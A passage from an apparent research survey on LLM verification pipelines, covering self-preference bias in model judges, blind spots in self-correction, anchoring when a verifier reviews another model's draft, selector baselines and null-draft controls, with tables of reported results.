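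This seems to contradict the cross-family advantage that Lu and colleagues found, but the experiments differ. The claims came from fixed datasets, so neither model judged its own text and favouritism could not affect the result. The family comparison also used classifiers that read each model's internal activations, not its written verdicts. The two studies' results could differ because of favouritism, the strength of the generators, or the method of reading the verdicts.

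### Mistakes a model misses only in its own turn

Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, tested whether a model corrects an error less often when the error appears to be its own. The software inserted the same faulty solution either into the model's own response, which the model then continued, or into the user's message. The blind spot is the relative loss in accuracy between the two:

blind spot = 1 − (accuracy with the error in its own response / accuracy with the error in the user's message)

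One version of Llama-3.1-8B reached the right answer 55.6% of the time when the error came from the user and 36.3% when the error was in its own response, a blind spot (relative drop) of 35%. The average blind spot across 14 open models without reasoning training was 64.5%, and Claude Sonnet 4's was 41.4%. Reasoning models had a small blind spot or none, and some did better when the error was in their own response.

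The models could often correct the error but didn't do so unprompted. Adding "Wait" after the faulty text reduced the blind spot by 89.3% on average. Tsui attributes the blind spot to training examples, which mostly show polished answers and almost never show a writer noticing and correcting a mistake.

The 64.5% figure comes from inserted errors, so it is a poor guide to how many real mistakes a second pass would catch. When Tsui put models' own errors in the user's message, which removes the blind spot, the models corrected only 4.3 to 10.8% of them. This suggests that many of the errors came from gaps in knowledge or reasoning.

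A second pass should present the candidate answer in a new conversation, as material for review, because asking the model to continue its earlier response makes the blind spot more likely. *Cross-Context Review* (2026) proposes reviewing in a fresh session partly for this reason, but does not measure the blind spot. A fresh session cannot remove correlated error, and it may not remove favouritism, since the answer's style is unchanged.

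### When preferring one's own answer is justified

*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026), a medical study, covers the newest models for which there is direct evidence of self-preference. Eight models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash, answered 620 questions from practising doctors. Each model then ranked all eight answers without seeing which model had written them. Ansari and colleagues compared the rank each model gave its own answer with the average rank the other seven gave it.

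All eight models ranked their own answers higher than the other models did, by 1.22 places on average. The difference was 2.94 places for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.32 for Qwen 3.8 27B. Showing which model wrote each answer reduced the difference slightly, so the models were not simply favouring their own names.

A model may prefer its own answer because that answer is better. Claude Opus 5 ranked its own answer above 99.4% of the competing answers, but the other judges usually ranked it first as well. Ansari and colleagues avoid this problem by holding the answer fixed, but that does not remove correlated error. A model that rates a certain treatment as best will recommend it and then rank that recommendation highly. Without reference answers, the rankings cannot show whether the model or the other seven judges were right, and physicians have not finished reviewing the answers.

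Benchmarks with known answers allow a better test. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) had 11 open-weight models compare their own answers with those of seven others. On MATH500, a set of competition problems, the largest Qwen2.5 model was right in 96.6% of the cases where it preferred its own answer and only one of the two answers was correct. Most of its self-preference was therefore justified.

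When only the other model was right, however, Qwen2.5-72B preferred its own wrong answer 86% of the time on MATH500 and 73% of the time on MMLU. These figures are weaker evidence of favouritism than they look, because they come from questions that the judge had already answered wrongly, and it might have preferred the same wrong answer from any model. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) subtracts an independent quality score from the judge's score for its own answer, which corrects for the answer's quality but not for the judge's difficulty with the question.

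### Comparing wrong answers only

Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, added the missing control. They measured how likely the judge was to prefer its own answer over a rival's on questions where its own was wrong or worse. They then replaced the judge's answer with another model's wrong or inferior answer and measured again. The question, the judge and the rival answer stayed the same, so any difference between the two measurements depended on the inferior answer and its author.

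Across 37,448 comparisons, only 10.4% of the original self-preference exceeded this control. The average conceals large differences between judges, as these results show. The fourth column follows by subtraction:

| Judge | Benchmark | Prefers own wrong answer | Prefers another model's wrong answer | Difference | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | MMLU | 62.0% | 42.7% | +19.3 | 50 |
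| Llama-3.3-70B | MMLU | 65.4% | 42.1% | +23.3 | 58 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | MMLU | 18.7% | 31.3% | −12.6 | 210 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | MATH500 | 54.1% | 34.1% | +20.0 | 20 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | MATH500 | 21.4% | 25.2% | −3.8 | 50 |

Seven of the 11 judges showed significant self-preference on MMLU, but only two did on MATH500. The results answer the objection fairly well. Most of the apparent bias disappears once the test accounts for how hard the judge finds the question, but some judges retain a preference of about 20 points that can't be justified by accuracy, because every answer in the comparison is wrong.

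Some of the remainder may not be favouritism. On MMLU, the difference rose steadily with size among the Qwen2.5 models, from 2.8 points at 3 billion parameters to 19.3 at 72 billion. Larger models also write more convincing mistakes, which could produce the same pattern. Roytburg and colleagues got similar but less precise results when they used only replacement answers from models of similar accuracy, or only those with the same wrong answer as the judge. The second check is especially useful because it also removes differences in which wrong answer was given.

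### Applying the test to a rewriting verifier

To adapt this test to a second pass, an evaluator collects questions that both the verifier's model (A) and a similarly accurate model (B) answered wrongly, preferably with the same wrong answer. The verifier reviews each answer in a separate call, with the same prompt and no author's name. An answer counts as accepted if the verifier's rewrite keeps its substance. Replacing it with a different wrong answer counts as a rejection, even though the score stays at zero.

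A third model (C), from another family, should review the same answers. It shows whether A's mistakes are simply more convincing. Here is an example with invented figures for 200 questions:

| Verifier | Accepts A's wrong answers | Accepts B's wrong answers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 140 | 100 | 20 points |
| Model C | 120 | 100 | 10 points |

Model A accepts its own mistakes 20 percentage points more often than B's. But model C also accepts A's mistakes 10 points more often than B's, so only the other 10 points suggest favouritism. The 100 wrong answers from B that A accepts are a separate problem, because favouritism towards its own text can't explain them. The evaluator can get a standard error by calculating the difference between the two differences for each question and treating those values as paired data.

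The main difficulty is finding enough questions. In the MATH500 tests by Roytburg and colleagues, between 20 and 144 of the 500 questions were usable for each judge. Using several saved answers per question would give more precise estimates, as long as the evaluator groups the answers by question.

The test also gives an upper bound on how much favouritism can affect the score. If model A gets 20% of a benchmark wrong and accepts an extra 10% of those errors because they are its own, the missed corrections lower the score by at most 2 points.

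A grader that favours its own model's wrong answers raises that model's score, but a rewriting verifier with the same bias leaves those answers uncorrected, so the model scores lower than it would with an equally capable verifier without the bias. When one verifier reviews every generator on a benchmark, the generators most like it may therefore gain least from the second pass, unless it also changes fewer of their right answers to wrong ones.

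## Comparing the pipeline with the verifier answering alone

Recovery and harm rates compare the rewritten answers with the drafts, so they can show that a second pass helped, but not whether the pipeline did better than its stronger model would have done alone. If the verifier is the stronger model, a large gain over the drafts may mean only that it is better at the task than the generator. To check this, an evaluator has to run the verifier on the same questions without the drafts.

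Zhang and Shrestha did this for 48 pairs of models. Let F be the accuracy of the final answers after review, G the accuracy of the generator alone, and S and W the accuracies of the stronger and the weaker model alone. They define four quantities:

gain over the generator = F − G

gain over the stronger model = F − S

capability gap = S − W

headroom = share of questions that the weaker model gets right and the stronger model gets wrong

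Headroom is the most that a perfect choice between the two models' independent answers could add to the stronger model's accuracy.

When the weaker model verifies, the generator is the stronger model, so the two gains are the same number. When the stronger model verifies, they differ by the capability gap:

gain over the generator = capability gap + gain over the stronger model

In the mathematics pair described earlier, Llama-3.1-8B scored 40.9% alone and Qwen3-8B scored 80.6%, a capability gap of 39.6 points. Qwen's review added 33.2 points to Llama's score, leaving the pipeline 6.4 points below Qwen alone. If Qwen had ignored every draft and answered as it does alone, the gain would have been the full 39.6 points. The headroom was only 1.2 points, so even a perfect choice between the two models' answers would have added little to Qwen's score.

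### Results in 96 directions

The study covers four domains: 2,500 competition mathematics problems, 2,500 knowledge questions from MMLU-Pro, 832 Python tasks from BigCodeBench, and 901 reasoning questions from three other benchmarks. Programs graded all the answers. Each domain has 12 pairs of models, and each model in a pair took a turn as the verifier.

Zhang and Shrestha chose the pairs so that gap and headroom both varied widely. The gaps run from 0.5 to 39.6 points. The counts below therefore describe a deliberately varied set, and a typical pair of models might do better or worse. They sorted the directions using paired 95% intervals:

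| Accuracy after review | Stronger model verifies | Weaker model verifies |
|---|---|---|
| Below the generator | 1 | 22 |
| No clear difference from the generator | 5 | 18 |
| Above the generator but below the stronger model | 22 | Not possible |
| Above the generator and level with the stronger model | 19 | Not possible |
| Above the stronger model | 1 | 8 |

The pipeline beat the stronger model answering alone in only 9 of the 96 directions. If review never changed the stronger model's accuracy, about two intervals would still be above zero by chance, so some of the nine gains are probably real, but perhaps not all. On average, a pipeline with a stronger verifier scored 7.6 points above the generator alone and 3.1 points below the verifier alone. A weaker verifier lowered the generator's accuracy by 1.6 points.

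The gain over the generator was also a poor guide to which pairs to use. When the verifier was the stronger model, each additional 10 points of capability gap was associated with 8.2 more points of gain over the generator, but 1.8 fewer points relative to the verifier answering alone. Choosing the pair with the largest gain over the generator would therefore tend to select one where review wasted much of the verifier's ability.

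In seven of the nine successes, a weaker model reviewed one that was at most 7 points better. Of the 26 directions where a weaker model reviewed a stronger one and the gap was under 8 points, seven beat the stronger model and seven did significantly worse. These two groups had similar headroom, and their verifiers were about equally likely to replace a wrong draft with a right answer of their own. But on questions that only the generator could answer alone, the final answer was right 92% of the time in the successful group and 72% in the other, so a slightly weaker verifier seems to succeed mainly by leaving right answers alone.

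All nine successes were in mathematics and knowledge. Results were worst in code, where stronger verifiers improved on the generator by only 2.7 points on average and no weaker verifier improved on it significantly.

### Splitting the gain by which model was right alone

To see where the points came from, Zhang and Shrestha sorted every question by whether each model answered it correctly alone and whether the final answer was right. The table gives the share of questions in each group, with the four domains weighted equally:

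| Right alone | Final answer | Stronger model verifies | Weaker model verifies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both models | Right | 40.4% | 40.4% |
| Both models | Wrong | 1.9% | 1.9% |
| Only the generator | Right | 5.8% | 15.7% |
| Only the generator | Wrong | 1.8% | 2.5% |
| Only the verifier | Right | 8.4% | 1.4% |
| Only the verifier | Wrong | 9.8% | 6.1% |
| Neither model | Right | 2.9% | 1.4% |
| Neither model | Wrong | 29.1% | 30.6% |

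The gain over the generator has three parts: the verifier's right answers that replaced wrong drafts, minus the generator's right answers that review lost, plus the net change on questions where the models agreed in being right or wrong. For a stronger verifier:

8.4 − 1.8 + (2.9 − 1.9) = 7.6 points

Zhang and Shrestha call the 8.4 points capability transfer, because the verifier also answers those questions correctly without a draft. Only about one point came from questions where the two models got the same result when answering alone. Part of that point may be luck, since almost any change to a prompt will turn some wrong answers right and some right answers wrong.

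In the same table, reviewing drafts helped the stronger verifier on 8.7% of questions and hurt it on 11.7%, a net loss of about 3 points compared with answering alone. The gains were the 5.8% where it kept a correct draft that it could not have produced itself and the 2.9% that neither model could answer alone. The losses were the 9.8% where it gave up its own correct answer and the 1.9% that both models would have got right alone.

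This split is based on outcomes, so some of the 8.4 points could still be genuine correction. The gain over the stronger model avoids this problem because calculating it requires only a second score for comparison.

### Anchoring on the draft

The largest loss in the table, 9.8%, consists of questions that the stronger model answered correctly on its own but got wrong after reading an incorrect draft, as in the divisor example.

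Zhang and Shrestha measured how often this happens by looking only at questions that exactly one of the two models gets right alone:

| Only this model is right alone | Final answer right, stronger model verifies | Final answer right, weaker model verifies |
|---|---|---|
| Generator | 76% | 85% |
| Verifier | 40% | 17% |

These are averages over directions, so they differ slightly from the ratios in the previous table. Even a stronger verifier lost most of the answers that it got right alone and the generator got wrong. In 53% of these losses, the stronger model gave the generator's wrong answer instead, compared with 65% when the weaker model verified. The copying is especially clear in programming tasks, because two models almost never write identical programs independently. The verifier never wrote the same program as the generator when working alone, but it returned an exact copy on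 21% of the tasks when reviewing the generator's program.

Anchoring removes almost all of the headroom, which averaged 7.5 points. After the stronger model reviewed the draft, a perfect choice between the draft and the final answer would have added only 0.6 points to that model's solo accuracy.

A verifier was more likely to give up a right answer it had reached alone when its own solution was long. Stronger verifiers kept 54% of these answers when their solo solution was in the shortest quarter and 39% when it was in the longest. Neither the length of the draft nor the probability the generator gave it made a detectable difference. These are only correlations, but they suggest that a verifier follows the draft because the question is hard for it, not because the draft is long or the generator gave it a high probability.

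### Self-review as a control

A verifier might also lose right answers for reasons unrelated to who wrote the draft. The review prompt could make it overcritical, or it might fail on a second attempt at a question it first got right by luck. Self-review tests both possibilities by giving the verifier the same prompt and question, but with its own earlier answer in place of the generator's.

Zhang and Shrestha ran this control in 11 directions and counted how many of the right answers that only the verifier had were still right at the end:

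| What the verifier reviewed | Mathematics, out of 468 | Knowledge, out of 493 |
|---|---|---|
| Its own answer | 467 | 449 |
| The generator's answer | 306 | 218 |

An overcritical prompt or an unlucky second attempt should have reduced the number of correct answers in both rows, so these can explain only a small part of the loss. In an earlier test, Ministral-8B correctly answered 22 questions that Qwen3-8B had missed. It still got all 22 right when it reviewed its own answers, but got none of them right when it reviewed Qwen3-8B's.

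The control doesn't show whether a verifier keeps its own answers because it favors its own text or because it keeps whatever answer it is given. Both conditions contain a real answer, so separating these explanations requires a null draft, which has no content to follow.

### Making the verifier commit first

Zhang and Shrestha's review prompt included an instruction to keep a correct solution, which might have encouraged the verifier to treat the draft as the default. They tried another prompt in four directions. The verifier had to solve the problem, write its own answer on a separate line, and only then consider the draft.

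The new prompt did not improve results. On the 421 questions that the verifier, but not the generator, answered correctly alone, the verifier kept 231 right answers (55%) with the new prompt, compared with 256 (61%) with the old one and 404 (96%) in self-review. When it committed to a right answer and the draft was wrong, it kept its answer in 143 of 144 cases. The losses occurred before the commitment, while the verifier was working with the draft already in its prompt. Of the 479 committed answers that differed from the answer the verifier gave alone, 270 matched the generator's. The verifier also skipped the commitment on many mathematics questions. Because the prompt told the verifier to ignore the draft instead of withholding it, the experiment provides little evidence about the effect of committing to an answer before seeing the draft.

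A real verifier-alone baseline needs a separate call. *Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors* (Gozel, 2026) tested this with Claude Opus 4.8 as a judge that scored programs without rewriting them. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote 96 solutions to a small Python task in batches of eight, and after each batch the software used the two highest-scoring solutions to prompt the next batch. Half of the score came from visible tests and half from the judge. Hidden tests showed which programs were correct.

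On a task about merging intervals, the ordinary judge gave high scores to 90 faulty programs out of 96 in one run and 93 in another. When the judge first wrote its own solution and compared the programs with it, the number fell to zero in both runs. On a task about parsing durations, the judge's own solution was wrong, and the same change raised the number of faulty programs with high scores from 37 and 41 in the two runs to 50 and 75.

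Gozel concludes that committing to an answer first moves the anchor from the candidate to the judge's own answer, so it helps only if the judge can do the task. The evidence is thin, because only two of the four tasks showed any effect. The success on intervals may also be partly luck, since Opus 4.8 solved that task in only one of three separate attempts. But the advice to have the judge solve some tasks first and score the results is sensible. Doing so takes few calls and measures the verifier's solo accuracy.

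Answering first doesn't make a model stick to a right answer, either. In *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct*, Qu, Fu and Hu (2026) had four open-weight models of 7 to 9 billion parameters answer 2,500 multiple-choice questions, then showed them the answers of six simulated peers and asked again. In the baseline, three peers chose the right option and the other three each chose a different wrong one.

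| Peers' answers | Right answers that became wrong | Wrong answers that became right |
|---|---|---|
| Mixed (baseline) | 15.6% | 32.7% |
| All six wrong | 62.9% | Not measured |
| All six right | Not measured | 51.5% |

Unanimous wrong peers added 47 points of harm, while unanimous right peers added only 19 points of benefit. That comparison exaggerates the asymmetry because the right answer already had the most votes in the baseline, so right peers had less room to help and wrong peers had more room to harm. Questions that a model missed at first are also likely to be harder. Comparing 62.9% with 51.5% is fairer, and that difference looks modest. One model, Qwen2.5-7B, followed unanimous peers almost regardless of whether they were right, abandoning 95.5% of its right answers and correcting 98.2% of its wrong ones.

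Asking the models in this study to reason step by step made them less likely to follow wrong peers, but also less likely to accept correct ones. Six unanimous peers probably influence a model more than a single draft does, although these peers gave no reasons and a draft usually includes them.

### Showing the verifier both answers

If anchoring comes from seeing only the generator's answer, showing the verifier its own solo answer as well might fix it. This takes a third call. Zhang and Shrestha tested it on mathematics and knowledge, giving the two answers as Response A and Response B without naming their authors. The accuracies below cover only the 9,653 cases in which exactly one model was right alone, so a coin toss between the answers would score 50%:

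| Method | Calls | Stronger model verifies | Weaker model verifies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger model alone | 1 | 73.2% | 73.2% |
| Ordinary review | 2 | 56.4% | 70.8% |
| Both answers, verifier's own first | 3 | 75.2% | 62.0% |
| Both answers, generator's first | 3 | 74.2% | 57.7% |
| Selector | 2 | 79.4% | 79.4% |

A stronger verifier recovered many of its own right answers and ended slightly above its solo accuracy. A weaker verifier did worse than in ordinary review because it went back to its own wrong answers. This fits Gozel's account of a moving anchor. The third call is therefore worth considering only when the verifier is the better model, but the selector did even better with one fewer call.

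### Reviewing with extended thinking

Nearly all of these runs had the models' extended thinking switched off, which is a serious limitation because many current models think at length before answering. Zhang and Shrestha ran a small check with thinking on 500 mathematics problems. Thinking raised Qwen3-8B's score when answering alone from 414 to 482. When it reviewed drafts instead, it scored about 3 points below that, whether the drafts came from Llama-3.1-8B or the larger Qwen3-32B, both answering without thinking.

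With thinking on, the verifier kept 93% of the answers it had right and Llama's drafts had wrong, up from 77%. Of the 18 it lost, only 3 changed to Llama's answer. With Qwen3-32B's drafts, it lost 21 of 64 such answers, and 14 of those changed to the draft's answer. Thinking therefore seems to protect a verifier from a weak generator's wrong answers but not from a strong one's, at least for this model.

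When both models in a pair could think, each solved 96 to 98% of the problems alone, and accuracy after review was within one point of the stronger model's. These scores left too little room to measure a benefit, so we would need harder problems to tell whether a thinking verifier adds anything to a thinking generator.

### Using the same two calls for a selector

Review takes two calls, so beating one call to the stronger model is an undemanding test. A fairer test compares review with other methods that use two calls. Zhang and Shrestha's selector lets both models answer independently, then returns one of the answers without calling a language model again. A small classifier estimates how likely each answer is to be right from features such as the token probabilities, the length of each response and whether the answers agree.

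They estimate the cost of a call by multiplying the model's parameters by the number of tokens it reads and writes. Both columns are relative to the stronger model alone:

| Method | Accuracy | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger model verifies | −3.0 points | 2.8 times |
| Weaker model verifies | −1.6 points | 2.6 times |
| Selector | +1.2 points | 1.9 times |

The selector was significantly more accurate than review by the stronger model in 34 of the 48 pairs and review by the weaker model in 28. It was not significantly less accurate in any pair. Review costs more mainly because the verifier has to read the whole draft, but the selector's cost advantage depends on pricing. If writing a token costs four times as much as reading one, which is closer to many providers' pricing, the two kinds of review cost 2.2 and 2.0 times as much as the stronger model alone, and the selector still costs 1.9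 times as much.

The selector also had the advantage of labelled training data, which the table doesn't show. In mathematics and knowledge, it learned from 1,000 questions with known answers for each pair, while the review prompt needed no training. A rule that needs no labels, choosing the answer with the higher average token probability, scored 3.7 points below the stronger model and did worse than either kind of review. Zhang and Shrestha reply that an evaluator needs labelled questions anyway to know which model is stronger. This is true, but ranking two models usually takes far fewer labels than training a classifier to choose between their answers.

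Even with labels, a gain of 1.2 points is small for nearly twice the cost. The selector recovered only about 15% of the headroom. JEV, a commercial judge that reads both answers, gained 4.1 points over the stronger model for a fee of $0.04 to $0.21 per thousand questions, so the classifier is part of the reason the selector gained so little.

The comparison leaves out asking the stronger model a second time. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) provides some evidence from a different task, in which models looked for 150 errors planted in a set of 30 code samples, tutorials and presentation scripts. One review by the model that wrote the material and one by a model from another developer together found 56.7% of the errors, compared with 42.7% for two reviews by the model that wrote it. But the mixed pair did not significantly beat two reviews by GPT-5.4, the best outside model, so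 the improvement could have come from using a better reviewer rather than a different one.

Selection can also use more than two answers. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* describes a selector that compares complete attempts at a task in pairs. On Terminal-Bench V2, a set of command-line tasks, choosing among five attempts by GPT-5.5 raised accuracy from 83.1% to 86.5%, while a perfect choice would have reached 92.1%. On SWE-bench Verified, which consists of real software bugs, the selector chose from three attempts, each by a different model, and scored 78.2%. The best of the three models scored 76.8% alone, a difference of 1.4 points, or 7 of 500 tasks. These selectors make many comparison calls, so their results don't show how selection compares with a single review when both use the same number of calls.

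### Commercial models

Zhang and Shrestha tested no closed models and none above 72 billion parameters. The closest test of more capable models is *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which used Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 at high reasoning effort on 116 medium and hard programming problems. The reviewer could read the draft but not run it.

| Writer | No review | Claude reviews | GPT-5.5 reviews |
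|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.4% | 91.4% | 82.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 71.6% | 89.7% | 84.5% |

Claude's review improved GPT-5.5's programs by 18.1 points, repairing 26 and breaking 5. Claude alone solved two more problems than the pair, at about half the cost ($0.23 per problem, compared with $0.44). When the roles were reversed, GPT-5.5 repaired 3 of Claude's programs and broke 13. As in the open-weight results, review produced a large gain over the generator but none over the stronger model.

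However, capability transfer probably doesn't explain the whole gain. GPT-5.5 gained 12.9 points by reviewing its own programs, more than two thirds of what Claude's review added. Some of the gain may also come from fixing formatting. In one case that Xiang and colleagues inspected, Claude fixed a failing program by removing code fences that had stopped the evaluation software from reading it. They don't report how many repairs were like this, so GPT-5.5's solo score could understate its ability. The study also tested only one pair of models on 116 problems, so we can't tell whether the result would hold for other frontier models.

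Small commercial models provide a useful warning about relying on solo scores to choose a verifier. In *Who Should Verify?*, GPT-5.4-mini and Haiku-4-5 each answered 803 of 1,000 knowledge questions correctly alone. Both then reviewed the same drafts by Haiku-5-5, of which 786 were right:

| Verifier | Right alone | Repaired | Broken | Right after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 803 | 93 | 66 | 813 |
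| Haiku-4-5 | 803 | 98 | 122 | 762 |

The pipeline scored 1.0 point above the stronger model with one verifier and 4.1 points below it with the other. The verifiers' solo scores did not predict this difference, which came from how many correct drafts each one changed to wrong answers. The solo score is the baseline the pipeline has to beat, but only testing the actual pairing can show whether it does.

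The study repeated this with each of four models writing the drafts. For each model, it used 700 separate questions to pick the best option, either keeping the drafts or using one verifier's reviews. These choices averaged 79.98% on the 1,000 test questions. When the options also included other models' solo answers, the average was 80.3%, the same score that GPT-5.4-mini and Haiku-4-5 each got alone.

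## Running controls that isolate the effect of the draft

Comparing a pipeline with its verifier alone shows whether the draft helps, but not why. Removing the draft also changes the prompt, because the verifier no longer has anything to review. The pipeline could outperform the verifier alone because the draft contained something useful, or because asking the model to check an answer makes it more careful. Ning and colleagues separate these explanations with a null draft, a placeholder that has the form of an answer but no content specific to the question.

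### Four runs and three effects

The design scores the same questions under four conditions:

| Condition | Model | Prompt | Draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| G | Generator | Answer the question | None |
| Q | Verifier | Answer the question | None |
| N | Verifier | Review the draft | Null draft |
| F | Verifier | Review the draft | The generator's answer |

Each row makes one change to the row above it, and each change has its own effect on accuracy:

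re-solving effect = Q − G

scaffold effect = N − Q

content effect = F − N

The re-solving effect is the difference between the two models when both answer directly. The scaffold effect is what the review prompt and the answer template add without any real draft. The content effect is what the generator's actual answer adds to that. When the three are summed, Q and N cancel, which leaves the total gain:

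F − G = (Q − G) + (N − Q) + (F − N)

### Writing a null draft for multiple choice

In this study, a real multiple-choice answer has three lines: a reason for the chosen option, a reason against the closest alternative, and a letter. The null draft has the same format, but both reasons are generic. The first is "This answer considers several possibilities but does not address the current question". A program picks the letter by hashing the question's text, so a question always gets the same letter and the four letters come up about equally often.

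The review prompt is identical for real and null drafts and does not name the model that wrote the draft. It instructs the verifier to look for errors in the reasons or the letter, then give its own best answer in the same three-line format.

Ning and colleagues avoided using a real answer to a different question as the placeholder, because it might still contain something helpful. A similar control in *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (Lin, 2026) shows how the choice of placeholder can affect the result. On questions about videos of music, switching to a model that can also process sound raised accuracy by 15.1 points. The new model kept 92% of that gain when Lin silenced the soundtrack, but only 69% with the soundtrack of another video. Sound therefore appears to account for 8% of the gain when the control is silence and 31% when it is a mismatched soundtrack, presumably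 because the wrong sound misleads the model. A misleading placeholder would likewise exaggerate the benefit of real drafts.

### The two GPQA pairs

Ning and colleagues tested two pairs of small commercial models on the 198 questions of GPQA Diamond. The effects below come from the counts of right answers, so some differ by 0.1 from what the rounded accuracies give:

| | GPT-5-mini reviews Gemini Flash Lite | Gemini Flash reviews GPT-4o-mini |
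|---|---|---|
| Generator alone (G) | 61.6% | 33.3% |
| Verifier, question only (Q) | 76.3% | 89.9% |
| Verifier, null draft (N) | 74.7% | 90.4% |
| Verifier, real draft (F) | 79.3% | 87.4% |
| Re-solving effect | +14.6 | +56.6 |
| Scaffold effect | −1.5 | +0.5 |
| Content effect | +4.5 | −3.0 |
| Total gain | +17.7 | +54.0 |

In the second pair, the effect of re-solving is larger than the total gain. On 104 of the 198 questions, GPT-4o-mini was wrong and Gemini Flash was right in all three of its runs, regardless of what it was given to read. With the real draft instead of the null draft, Gemini Flash lost 10 right answers and gained 4. The generator's draft was wrong for 9 of the 10 lost answers, which looks like anchoring. But it was also wrong for 3 of the 4 gained answers, so some of these changes are probably chance, and the content effect of −3.0 is not significant (p = 0.18).

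The 54 points may also exaggerate the difference between the models. The prompt allows two short reasons and no other text, which leaves GPT-4o-mini little room to work anything out, because it does not reason separately before it answers.

The content effect in the first pair is positive, with 16 answers gained and 7 lost (p = 0.095). The draft was wrong in 11 of the 16 gains, so most of them didn't come from GPT-5-mini reusing a correct draft. Criticising a wrong answer may have led the verifier to the right one, or the gains may reflect random variation between attempts. One run isn't enough to distinguish between these explanations.

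### Harder questions and reversed roles

Ning and colleagues also used 451 questions from Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), and repeated both benchmarks with the roles reversed, so that the weaker model reviewed the stronger one:

| Verifier and generator | Benchmark | Re-solving | Scaffold | Content | Total gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini reviews Flash Lite | HLE | +4.9 | +0.9 | +1.8 | +7.5 |
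| Gemini Flash reviews GPT-4o-mini | HLE | +30.4 | −1.8 | −2.4 | +26.2 |
| Flash Lite reviews GPT-5-mini | GPQA | −14.6 | −5.1 | +14.6 | −5.1 |
| GPT-4o-mini reviews Gemini Flash | GPQA | −55.6 | −3.5 | +26.8 | −32.3 |
| Flash Lite reviews GPT-5-mini | HLE | −3.8 | −0.7 | +2.9 | −1.6 |
| GPT-4o-mini reviews Gemini Flash | HLE | −30.6 | −1.1 | +12.0 | −19.7 |

On HLE, as on GPQA, most of the gain with a stronger verifier comes from re-solving, and neither content effect is significant. When the weaker model verifies, strong drafts clearly help it. The content effect is positive in all four reversed runs and significant in all but HLE with GPT-5-mini as the generator, where only 18% of the drafts were right.

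Every reversed pipeline scored below its generator. On GPQA, 89.9% of Gemini Flash's drafts were correct, but after GPT-4o-mini reviewed them, the score fell 32.3 points to 57.6%. GPT-4o-mini still scored 26.8 points higher with the drafts than with a placeholder. A positive content effect therefore means that the draft helped the verifier, but it doesn't justify having that verifier review the draft.

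### The contrasting case of code

Code generation gave a very different result. On 1,054 problems from LiveCodeBench, a set of competitive programming tasks, the null draft was an empty Python program. Given this draft, GPT-5-mini rose from 61.1% to 87.0% and Gemini Flash from 43.1% to 86.0%, scaffold effects of 25.9 and 42.9 points. Real drafts from the weaker models led to lower scores than the empty program, by 3.1 and 7.9 points, and both differences are significant.

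Ning and colleagues think the empty program prompts the verifier to complete and repair a working submission. This is plausible, but when a placeholder doubles a model's score, the evaluator should also check how many of the solo programs failed because of formatting or input handling.

The code results also show why the question-only run is not enough. Gemini Flash scored lower with GPT-4o-mini's drafts than with an empty template. But it scored 78.1% with the drafts and 43.1% without any, so a comparison with the question-only run makes the drafts appear to add 35 points. Ning and colleagues call a comparison of F with Q a conservative test of whether drafts are useful, because any benefit of the review prompt counts towards F. That actually makes the test lenient, since F can beat Q even when the drafts are useless.

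### Effects that depend on the order

The three effects always add up to the total gain, but the sizes of the first two depend on which change comes first. *Decomposition scheme matters more than you may think* (2021) illustrates this with instant coffee, which needs both powder and water. A step-by-step calculation assigns all the pleasure of drinking it to one of them, depending on which goes into the cup first.

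Ning and colleagues change the model first and the prompt second. Their reversed runs contain the data for the opposite order, because each generator also served as a verifier and received null drafts. For GPT-4o-mini and Gemini Flash on LiveCodeBench, the two orders give:

| Order | Change of model | Review prompt and null draft | Content | Total gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model first | +14.6 | +42.9 | −7.9 | +49.6 |
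| Prompt first | +59.5 | −2.0 | −7.9 | +49.6 |

The scaffold raised Gemini Flash's score by 42.9 points and slightly lowered GPT-4o-mini's. The gain on code therefore required both the scaffold and a better model, and attributing most of it to either one is misleading. On GPQA, the order of the changes hardly matters. Changing the prompt first gives scaffold effects of −4.0 and −2.5 instead of −1.5 and +0.5, and re-solving still accounts for nearly all of the gain.

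A common remedy is to average each effect over all possible orders, which gives its Shapley value. *Attributing Differences Between Forecast Runs to Input Changes* (2026) recommends this for explaining why two financial forecasts differ. Averaging the two orders here would credit 37.0 points to the model and 20.4 to the scaffold. These averages don't depend on the order, but they hide the most useful finding, that the scaffold helps one model and not the other. Publishing the score of every run is better because readers can then calculate the averages and also see this difference.

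The content step could also come before the change of model. That would require a fifth run, in which the generator reviews its own draft.

### What a null draft still contains

A null draft for a multiple-choice question names an option, and even a bare letter can influence models. Ravikiran and Vohra (2026), in *When Models Defer to Wrong Answers*, took questions that four models had answered correctly and added a sentence saying that another AI assistant had chosen a particular wrong option. Claude Sonnet 4.6 switched to that option 1.3% of the time, GPT-5.4 7.0%, Gemma-4-31B 11.1% and Qwen3-32B 18.1%. The models had to reply with a letter and no reasoning. The study doesn't report how often they would have switched to the same option without the added sentence, so the lowest rates may be noise.

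Labelling a suggestion as worthless doesn't fully remove its influence. *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (Guo, Pabbaraju and colleagues, 2026) reports that two small reasoning models became more likely to choose a suggested option even when the prompt described its source as never correct.

Even a slight tendency to adopt the null draft's letter is enough to distort the results. Suppose a verifier gets 90% of four-option questions right alone and adopts the null draft's letter on 5% of questions, regardless of whether it is right. The letter is wrong three quarters of the time, so N falls by about 3 points. This makes the scaffold effect look about 3 points worse than it should and the content effect about 3 points better, an error as large as the content effect in the second GPQA pair.

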